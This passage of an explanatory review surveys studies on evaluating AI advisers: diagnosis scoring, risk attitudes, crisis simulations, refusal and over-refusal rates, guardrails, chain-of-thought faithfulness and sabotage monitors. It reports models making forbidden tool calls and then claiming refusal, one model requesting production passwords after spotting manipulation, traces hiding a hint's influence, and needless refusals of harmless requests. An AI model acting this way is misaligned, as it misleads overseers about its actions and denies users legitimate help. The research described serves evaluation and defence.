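This seems to contradict the *Science* article, in which o1-preview's list contained the right diagnosis in 78.3% of the journal cases. Most of the conflict comes from the marking. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit to any list that included the true diagnosis, whereas Rao and colleagues failed any answer that left out a correct option or included an incorrect one. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it fails about 80% of such questions even if it never settles on an answer too soon. Rao and colleagues also measured the average proportion correct, which was about 21 percentage points lower for questions about possible diagnoses than for those about the final diagnosis, so the weakness is real but smaller than the failure rate suggests.

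Neither way of marking is right for every use. For an emergency doctor, a list that contains the dangerous diagnosis and two unnecessary ones is far better than a short list without it. For someone at home, a long list of alarming diseases might itself do harm. The weights given to missed and unnecessary diagnoses should depend on how much harm each error does, as should the threshold for sending a patient to hospital.

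Failing to list the alternatives also isn't quite the same as premature commitment. An evaluator could test for premature commitment directly by revealing a case in stages, with early facts that point towards the wrong disease, and checking whether the model revises its diagnosis when a later test result contradicts it. Running the same case with the facts in a different order would show how much the first impression influenced the diagnosis.

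The study counts 11 of its 21 models as reasoning models, including o1, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4. The other ten, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek V3, it counts as ordinary ones. The reasoning group averaged 0.76 on the study's overall score and the others 0.67. That score is an unusual one. Rao and colleagues draw a model's accuracy in five areas as a five-sided figure and measure its area as a share of the largest possible. If the accuracies are $a_1,\dots,a_5$, in order around the figure, the score is

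$$S=\frac{a_1a_2+a_2a_3+a_3a_4+a_4a_5+a_5a_1}{5}$$

A model with the same accuracy *a* in every area therefore scores *a*². The scores of 0.76 and 0.67 correspond to accuracies of about 87% and 82%, a gap of 5 points instead of 9. In the study's own analysis of individual questions, the advantage is 4 points. Squaring exaggerates the gaps between models but hardly changes their ranking.

Even those 4 points may be an underestimate. The researchers left reasoning switched off in models that had a setting for it, so some of the "reasoning models" may have answered more or less as text generators. The study therefore shows little about how well a current model diagnoses with its reasoning on. It also did not have physicians answer the same questions, so it is unknown how many would have produced a perfect list.

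### Unsafe instructions and irrelevant facts

An adviser also needs to object when someone asks for something dangerous. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how a team led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested this on 20 models in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers wrote instructions that conflicted with a patient's safety and had each model choose between harmful and safe actions. Some runs included a short reminder to verify the request or pass it to someone more senior. The study used 601 cases, 100 of them from a database of real hospital records, and repeated runs under different wordings produced more than 10 million answers.

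A reminder of a sentence or two cut the rate at which the models chose a harmful action from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. Since the reminder added no medical knowledge, this suggests that many of the errors came from obeying instructions. Harmful choices in one case out of ten would still be far too many for a hospital, but multiple-choice cases written to provoke mistakes can't show how often such choices would occur on a real ward. Evaluators who use this method should also include safe instructions, just as good refusal tests include harmless requests.

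All 20 were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nordqvist doesn't identify which of them reason, so the result can't be attributed to reasoning models or to text generators.

When the researchers ran each case ten times, the answer stayed in the same category in 80.4% of the groups of ten runs. In some of the other groups, it switched between safe and harmful. A model that chooses the harmful action in one run out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a test that runs the case once, but a 35% chance of passing one that runs it ten times and allows no harmful answers.

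The simplest test of consistency is to repeat a question word for word, and a more demanding one is to change something that shouldn't matter. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a trial with 12 models and 33 cases written by physicians. When a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug accompanied the case, the share of answers choosing that drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. This shift is a fault because the patients were the same with and without the advertisement. A test of accuracy would miss it wherever the drug was an acceptable choice, as it might have been for some of those patients.

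Testing for consistency is therefore particularly useful where experts disagree or the outcome is years away. An evaluator can see that a model recommends borrowing only when that option is listed first, even without knowing whether the charity should borrow.

### Measuring an attitude to risk

A consistent model with accurate estimates can still give advice that doesn't suit the person asking. As in the emergency cases, two models may give the same estimate of a patient's risk but use different thresholds for sending the patient to hospital. Marking one of them wrong would hide why their advice differs, and more medical training wouldn't change the thresholds.

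The University of Florida experiments with drones, investments and triage separate a model's estimate of a risk from its willingness to accept it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people rate the danger of each situation from 0 to 100. They recorded the decision separately, on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). A fitted curve then gave the average decision, $E(x)$, at each level of perceived risk *x*, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the area under the curve summed up the attitude:

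$$A=\int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

A model that chooses the boldest option when it estimates the risk to be below 0.4, and the most cautious option otherwise, scores 5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. A model that switches at 0.7 scores 3.8. An evaluator can see this difference without knowing whether either model estimated the risk correctly.

The score is meaningful only if a model behaves fairly consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its usual category for a given level of perceived risk in 99% to 100% of trials, while Grok 4 did so in only 66% of the triage trials. Grok 4 was also the most aggressive of the six models in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

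The other five models came in the same order in all three tasks. Leaving out the exception after seeing the results exaggerates the agreement, but chance is still a poor explanation. Three random orderings of five models match once in 14,400 times, and being free to choose which of the six models to drop raises that to at most about one in 2,400. So a model's attitude in one field partly predicts its attitude in another. But one of the six models was an exception, so a hospital shouldn't judge a model by how it invests money. The drone task may also measure skill as well as attitude, since a model that is bad at correcting for wind will look reckless.

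A model's attitude to risk can change when its developer retrains it. The Florida team found significant differences between models before and after training on human feedback, according to gHale. Ouyang and Yun, who studied 50 models, found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more averse to risk, and that prompts did not remove the extra caution. That caution may be welcome in triage, but in finance it can mean turning down worthwhile investments. Each new version of a model needs its attitude to risk tested again, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

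Reasoning also seems to affect how models choose between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices such as a 70% chance of $100 against another prospect. They compared the answers with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched that agent closely, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model, stayed below 0.5. Their choices also shifted with the order of the options and with whether the options were framed as gains or losses, but these changes made little difference to the reasoning models. When a list of past outcomes replaced the stated odds, both groups moved away from the agent's choices, the conversational models much further.

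Comparisons between open models built on the same base model suggest that training in mathematics is the main cause. The experiment used only three pairs of gambles, but the two groups differed clearly. It provides better evidence than the medical studies that reasoning training changes how a model decides.

Maximising the average payoff isn't always good advice, however. Suppose the charity must pay £4,000 in wages on Friday. One option brings in £5,000 for certain. The other has a 60% chance of bringing in £10,000 and a 40% chance of nothing, for an average of £6,000. A model that goes by the average will recommend the gamble however the treasurer words the question, and the staff will go unpaid four times in ten. An evaluator should include cases like this one, mentioning the wages in some versions to see whether the model takes them into account, and leaving them out of others to see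 whether it asks about any payments due.

### Simulated crises

Military and foreign-policy advice is even harder to test because nobody can know what would have happened if a government had acted differently, so researchers use simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another. Some games could run for 40 turns, while others had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns that the software announced to the models and enforced.

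Varying the deadline is a good idea because a model that waits patiently when it has plenty of time may act differently when waiting means losing. But this design makes the deadline's effect hard to isolate. The games with deadlines used different scenarios (a first strike or a standoff) from the open-ended ones (an alliance or a shift in power), so either the deadline or the scenario could explain a change in behaviour. Gemini played 10 of its 14 games against a deadline and Claude played 6 of 14, so a count of how often each model escalated would partly measure which games it played. Each model's moves also depended on its opponent's. A cleaner test would run one scenario many times against the same opponent, with and without the deadline.

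The Florida method would fit such games well. Before each move, the software could prompt the model for the probability that the other side is about to attack, and record the move separately. If the model estimates 5% and strikes first anyway, it accepts very little risk of being attacked, and its operator would have to set an explicit threshold for striking or not let the model make that decision. If it estimates 90% when experienced analysts reading the same messages estimate 5%, it has misread the situation, and changing the threshold won't help.

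## Testing for harmful answers, plans and actions

Medical cases and crisis games test how well a model advises someone whose aims it is meant to serve. An evaluator must also test how the model responds to harmful requests, and whether it causes harm while carrying out innocent ones. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps with either, even though it gives a model a chance to notice what is wrong with a request before answering. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measure. With reasoning switched on, one model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and another produced more safe plans but also more dangerous ones.

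### Training a model to reason about its rules

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding it for similar ones. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to recall written safety rules and apply them in its reasoning trace. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a common version. Each training request belongs to a safety category with its own written policy. A teacher model uses the policy to reason about the request and write a response, and a second model learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the response. In use, the second model receives only the request and has to recall the policy.

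If this works, it should reduce both unnecessary refusals and harmful answers. A model asked which common medicines are dangerous together could work out that patients and carers often need to know, and answer. It could also recognise a harmful request presented as fiction, and refuse.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether models' reasoning affects whether they refuse. They gave four open reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones, and used four classifier programs to judge whether each final answer was a refusal. For every token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and uses it to calculate the probabilities for the next token. The researchers took the representation at the first token of the reasoning trace, before any visible reasoning, and fitted a simple formula (a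 linear probe) to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. They tested the probe on prompts they hadn't used to fit it.

They scored the probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen case that ended in compliance:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{refuse}}>s_{\text{comply}})$$

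Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Ri and colleagues give the figure as at least 0.85 in their conference abstract. The probe did well within each set of prompts, so it was doing more than distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The first word of the trace was almost useless for prediction. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that reasoning models favour openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" even when they then refuse.

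Predicting a model's final answer correctly doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because many requests are so clear-cut that the answer is predictable before any reasoning begins. Ri and colleagues therefore also kept only the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace and had the model write eight final answers from that point. Disagreement among the eight is measured by 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that were refusals. It is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if each answer were decided by a coin flip. After the first 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model. An average of 0.2 would arise if one answer differed from the other seven in a little under half of the sets and the remaining sets were unanimous.

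Later reasoning could still change all eight answers in the same way, so comparing answers with and without reasoning is more direct. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Where it changed, reasoning mostly made three of the four models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests. It made the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, more likely to refuse both, so no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

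Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, which looks like the model having second thoughts. The researchers generated 100 answers from the text before each switch and 100 from the text after it, and 71% to 92% of the switches made no significant difference. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already went one way. The switches that made a significant difference nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so these models do occasionally deliberate about safety.

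All four models are fairly small, and larger models may make better use of their reasoning. Outsiders can't repeat the probe on the leading closed models because those models' hidden representations are not public.

### Fewer harmful answers, more needless refusals

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful prompts, under several kinds of attack, and ranked them by how often they responded unsafely. The three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to reflect on a request partway through and stop complying.

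The ranked models come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning. Gemma-3-27B, which doesn't have a reasoning mode, was also in the top five, while models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 were among the most vulnerable. The score also doesn't measure needless refusals. Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, ranked safest of the 32, refused 44.9% of their harmless prompts, the highest rate among the four models they tested.

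*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) takes needless refusals into account by subtracting them:

$$\text{Cal}=R_{\text{harmful}}-R_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each *R* is the share of prompts that the model refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and one that refuses everything, or nothing, scores 0. The harmless prompts came from a set written to look suspicious. The study compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same family:

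| Reasoning model | Score | Ordinary model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.74 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 0.43 | Qwen3 235B, ordinary version | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.47 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.83 |

Only DeepSeek's reasoning model was clearly better than the model it was paired with. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful prompts, the third-highest rate among the 17 models, but it also refused 49% of harmless prompts and ranked sixteenth on the combined score.

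That score treats the two errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90% of harmful prompts and about 7% of harmless ones. In a test with 100 prompts of each kind, o4-mini would give 6 fewer harmful answers and 42 more needless refusals. With that mix of prompts, o4-mini is therefore the better choice if a harmful answer is more than seven times as bad as a needless refusal. Evaluators should report both rates so that deployers can weigh the two errors for their own use.

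Ri and colleagues tested nine methods for making reasoning models safer and concluded that they mostly exchange one error for the other. With a method called ThinkSafe, Qwen3-8B's rate of complying with harmful prompts fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, while its rate of refusing harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. By the same arithmetic as above, the combined score rose from 0.071 to 0.245, because harmful compliance fell by more than refusals of harmless prompts rose. The model may still not be usable, since refusing nearly half of harmless requests like these would frustrate many honest users.

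Switching reasoning on and off in one model removes most of the differences between companies. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, did this with four sizes of Qwen3. Unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose at every size:

| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
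| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with different prompts and a different judge. They found that reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model less safe, mid-sized ones safer, and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, less safe. So the direction of the effect varies even within one family of models.

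How a model learned to reason seems to affect its safety more than whether it reasons. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models trained to imitate worked solutions with the chat models they started from. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused 95% of a set of harmful requests, but two reasoning models built on it refused only 46% and 49%. The new training had apparently undone much of the earlier safety training. The drop isn't always so large. A reasoning model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model still refused 89%, down from 96%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that just asking an ordinary model to think step by step made only small and inconsistent changes in needless refusals.

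### Unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer

A reasoning model can write something dangerous in its trace and then refuse the request in its answer. How much this matters depends on who can read the trace. The makers of closed models usually hide it or show a summary, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it and use any dangerous instructions it contains, despite the refusal. Whether the trace reflects what determined the answer is a separate question.

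Zhao and colleagues counted responses that combined an unsafe reasoning trace with a safe answer, using prompts designed to get around refusals. In the 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, 17.05% of responses fit this pattern, and only 11.20% were safe throughout. About 60% of the model's safe answers therefore came after unsafe reasoning. For the other three models, the share was between 71% and 100%. In another 8.45% of the 70-billion-parameter model's responses, a safe trace led to an unsafe answer. Evaluators who check only the trace or only the answer will therefore miss some failures.

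Gao and colleagues examined the traces of 19 reasoning models responding to 1,128 harmful queries. GPT-4o divided each trace into short passages and labelled them by function, such as guessing the user's intent, pointing out a problem or supplying harmful content. The share of text in harmful passages ranged from 1.85% for Qwen3-32B to 41.25% for the smallest DeepSeek model. Models with more harmful text in their traces also gave riskier answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show how well a particular trace predicts its own answer.

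On questions about cybersecurity and privacy, the models often recognised the user's bad intention but still gave the most usable answers of any category. The overall safety score in SafeRBench doesn't show details like this, and longer responses raise it, so the separate measures are more informative.

Companies often put a guardrail model, a classifier that looks for unsafe text, between the main model and the user. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 of them on 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer in English and Chinese. Three large language models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail catches), for four of the guardrails:

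| Guardrail model | Prompts | Final answers | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 83.6% | 75.7% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 69.9% | 59.6% |

Fourteen of the 18 guardrails did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on traces. They were also bad at identifying the passage that made a text unsafe. Two of the four models that wrote the traces had their ability to refuse deliberately removed. The benchmark therefore contains plenty of unsafe text for testing guardrails, but it can't measure how often an ordinary model's trace is unsafe.

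Guardrails' weak results on traces also matter for research that uses guardrails as judges. Li and colleagues counted a response as safe only if both its trace and its answer were safe, and used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to judge both. They ran it nine times on each response and took a majority vote, which reduces random errors but not errors the guardrail makes every time. Part of the measured difference between reasoning and ordinary models could therefore come from the judge's errors.

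Latif and colleagues suggest reporting the share of unsafe answers separately from the share of responses with anything unsafe in the reasoning or the answer. They also record how often the model produced an answer. A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning hasn't refused, but a poorly written scoring program might count that as a refusal.

### Safe words and forbidden actions

When asked for donors' bank details, the charity's agent might export the file and then reply that it can't share them. Someone who read only the reply would miss the export. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asked for data that was off limits under each field's rules. A program checked every tool call against those rules, and a separate check looked for a refusal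 in the final message.

All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in words. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Even when the prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs, or roughly 5%. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7% of the runs in which it refused.

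Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The simulated tools returned sensitive data whatever the query, so a model would count as failing even if it looked up a record and then declined to pass on the contents. By definition, the final message in these cases contained none of the planted personal data. Unauthorised access is still a breach in a hospital or a bank, but a less serious one than disclosure.

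A model can score well on avoiding forbidden actions because it rarely acts. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it made no tool call at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Evaluators should therefore include permitted tasks that need the same tools, to find out whether a model is careful or just inactive.

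Telling GPT-5.2 to check for authorisation raised the share of its runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, so a deployer should test the exact system prompt that the product will use. Software that blocked forbidden calls greatly reduced leaks but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls.

The experiment included cases where reasoning failed to prevent a dangerous action, though it did not compare results with and without reasoning. In 222 of 254 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model identified the danger in its reasoning trace and went ahead anyway, according to a rough keyword-based classification. In one trace, the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it and listed reasons not to cooperate. It then requested production passwords on the grounds that the access controls would stop it if necessary, and blocking software happened to be running in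 that case.

### Plans that work and plans that are safe

An innocent request can also lead to harm. A household robot told to put down a knife near a child can leave it on the table, where the child could reach it, or shut it in a drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, and a filter for harmful requests would not block the instruction.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a set of 12,279 tasks of this kind. Its main comparison tests 23 models on the 1,044 hardest tasks. The model receives the facts of the situation, such as the child's presence, but isn't told which actions are dangerous. A program then simulates the plan. Feasibility is the share of plans that reach the goal, and safety is the share that reach it without triggering a danger. Safety intention is the share that would avoid danger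 if every step could be carried out, so a careful plan gets credit even if some of its steps would fail.

Reasoning raised the safety score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 37.4 points and lowered those of two Qwen3 models by 4.9 and 12.5 points. The first three columns of figures below show why, and the last is the difference between feasibility and safety:

| Model | Reasoning | Feasible | Avoids danger | Safe | Feasible but dangerous |
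|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Off | 51.4% | 46.4% | 19.0% | 32.4% |
| | On | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 25.1% | 52.0% | 8.2% | 16.9% |
| | On | 15.9% | 56.3% | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Off | 44.3% | 50.0% | 15.7% | 28.6% |
| | On | 22.5% | 49.8% | 3.2% | 19.3% |

Across all 23 models, safety is close to feasibility multiplied by the share that avoids danger. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's model would have scored about 46% for safety (0.993 × 0.464) even if it had become no better at avoiding danger, so about 27 of the 37 points it gained came from better planning. The Qwen3 models' scores fell because fewer of their plans worked, though they avoided danger as well as before or slightly better.

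The last column supports the opposite conclusion, because with reasoning DeepSeek's model produced more workable dangerous plans and the Qwen3 models produced fewer. Reasoning made DeepSeek's model much safer per completed task, which is the relevant measure for someone choosing a robot that must get the job done. But it made the model worse for someone worried about how many dangerous plans reach the robot, unless the unworkable plans also do harm before they fail.

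Models that plan well don't necessarily plan safely. Gemini 3 Pro failed to find a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, yet nearly one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger. Three closed reasoning models avoided danger 71% to 81% of the time, while every other model, including the open reasoning models, stayed below 57%. The makers of the closed models may have trained them differently, but they haven't published enough detail to show how. Models were worse at avoiding breaches of privacy and social norms than physical dangers, even though the plans involved were shorter. This is a concern for uses such as the charity's, where most of the possible harm isn't physical.

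### Reasoning models as safety filters

Developers also use language models as filters to check other models' inputs and outputs. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that reasoning raises these filters' accuracy but can make them worse in practice. Their filters score each text by how likely it is to be unsafe, and the operator chooses a threshold for raising an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more unsafe texts.

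With reasoning and the default threshold, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until the model flagged only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. The version that answered without reasoning caught 40.0% at the same false-alarm rate.

This happens because the model becomes overconfident as it reasons. Its score moves towards 0 or 1, whether or not it is right. In one case, the model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. Once false alarms score as high as correct ones, no threshold can separate them. Without reasoning, doubtful cases tend to get middling scores, so a strict threshold removes them.

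False alarms matter so much because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful and that a filter catches 95% of them. It catches 950. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only 8.7% of its alarms are right. At 0.1%, it raises 999 false alarms and about half of its alarms are right. In general, with a share π of requests harmful, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

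$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Applying the rates that Chegini and colleagues measured to the same million requests gives these results:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 769 | 152,847 | 0.5% |
| Reasoning, 1% false positives | 138 | 9,990 | 1.4% |
| No reasoning, 1% false positives | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% |

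Real traffic contains many requests that no filter would mistake for harmful, so the false alarm rate may be lower in use than on test sets. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But the reasoning filter would still look better on headline accuracy, even though it is the wrong choice here for an operator who can't tolerate many false alarms.

The result doesn't hold for every task. On a set of questions about Covid-19, where the task was to spot answers unsupported by a source document, reasoning raised the catch rate of a model called QwQ-32B from 26.6% to 70.6% at 1% false positives. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it further, to 79.2%, and across the document-checking sets the average generally matched or beat the better of the two modes. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly. On several safety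 sets, no threshold on the stated numbers caught any unsafe texts at 1% false positives.

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens to flagged requests. The filter with 95% recall and 1% false positives raises 10,940 alarms. If a person spends a minute on each, the review takes about 182 hours. If every flagged request is blocked instead, 9,990 honest users get a refusal. A second filter that checks only the flagged requests would cut the false alarms to about 100, and the pair would still catch about 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, if the second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's. Filters trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same texts, so an operator should test the pair together before relying on these figures.

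## What the written reasoning can and cannot show

A reasoning trace gives an evaluator evidence that text generators did not provide. If the charity's model recommends a loan and its trace refers to the interest rate, the supplier's terms and next month's wages, the treasurer can check each of them. But the model may have favoured the loan because the treasurer's question made borrowing sound like the preferred choice, and the trace may not mention that. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what actually determined the answer. Nobody can measure it just by reading the trace, because a made-up justification can look as sensible as a real one. Researchers therefore change the prompt or the trace and see how this affects the answer.

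### Planting a hint

In a hint test, an evaluator asks a multiple-choice question twice and the second time adds a remark such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model answers A the first time and C the second, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Scoring has to account for changes that would happen without the hint, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose each question has four options and, over 1,000 questions, the model switches to the hinted option 200 times when the hint is added and to each of the other two options 20 times. Chance would account for about 20 of the 200 switches, leaving about 180 caused by the hint. If the traces mention the hint in 60 of the 200, the model disclosed the hint's influence in 60 of about 180 cases, or a third.

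Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often followed such hints without mentioning them in their chains of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), they found that these models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

A model that fails a hint test isn't necessarily hiding anything. It can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its written reasoning. The same model might still write down every step of a long calculation because it couldn't finish otherwise. Hint tests are most informative about influences that act quickly, such as the order of the options or an advertisement next to the question, which are common in requests for advice.

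Newer experiments compare the trace with the model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) fitted probes, like the ones that predicted refusals, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. So the model's internal state carried information about the hint that a reader of the trace couldn't recover. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to locate where a trace goes wrong by translating the activity of successive layers into words at each token.

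### Altering the trace

The other main test keeps the question the same and changes the reasoning. If an evaluator alters a step and the answer stays the same, the step may not have affected the answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), experiments of this kind in 2023 and 2024 found signs of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models.

The most detailed recent version comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took nine open reasoning models and collected 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models they tested could solve. They cut each correct trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

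- adding a correct step written by a different model
- rewording the whole trace so far
- scattering random characters through the last step
- replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- inserting a false mathematical fact
- replacing the last step with the start of some unrelated reasoning

The original model then continued from the altered text eight times, and counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right. In most conditions, models were robust on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often than the smallest one, and early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between steps.

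Rewording did the most consistent damage in mathematics, even though it kept the meaning. Normally about 15% of the sentences in a trace express doubt ("wait", "let me check"). After rewording, only about 8% did, and seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the remaining reasoning at least 53% longer for every model.

However, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model didn't use the trace or that it found the fault and corrected it. The examples that von Recum and colleagues print fit the second explanation. After a passage about slavery appeared in the middle of a problem about two-digit numbers, the model wrote that the passage was off topic and returned to the problem. The extra length also suggests that models redid the damaged part in writing. But every model could already solve every problem, so some of the problems may have needed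 little written reasoning. The experiment measured robustness and can't establish how faithful the traces were.

An evaluator can reduce the ambiguity by changing a figure in the written reasoning and checking whether what follows changes too. If a model works out 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68, the evaluator could change the 68 to 86. An answer of 426 would show that the model had used the written figure. If the answer is still 408 and the trace contains no correction, the model got it some other way.

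Part of a trace can also be unnecessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer, and called such reasoning "performative". Most of the apparent second thoughts in the refusal experiments changed nothing either. A long weighing of options in a trace therefore doesn't mean that the outcome was open throughout.

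### Useful even when incomplete

For some purposes, a trace that reveals a problem is enough, even if it isn't faithful. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended reading traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They said the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

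The case for checking a model's written reasoning is that a hard enough task forces the model to write down intermediate results. If causing harm takes many steps of thought, some of those steps should appear in the text, even if it leaves out other influences on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

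Traces can help a monitor a great deal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, includes two tests in which a model looks for sabotage in 263 records of agents' work. With the threshold set to flag 1.5% of harmless records, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions and 99% when it also saw their reasoning. The older GPT-5.5 caught 56% and 99%, so access to the traces mattered far more than which model did the monitoring. The agents in this test wrote informative traces, and a monitor would gain less from an agent that writes less down.

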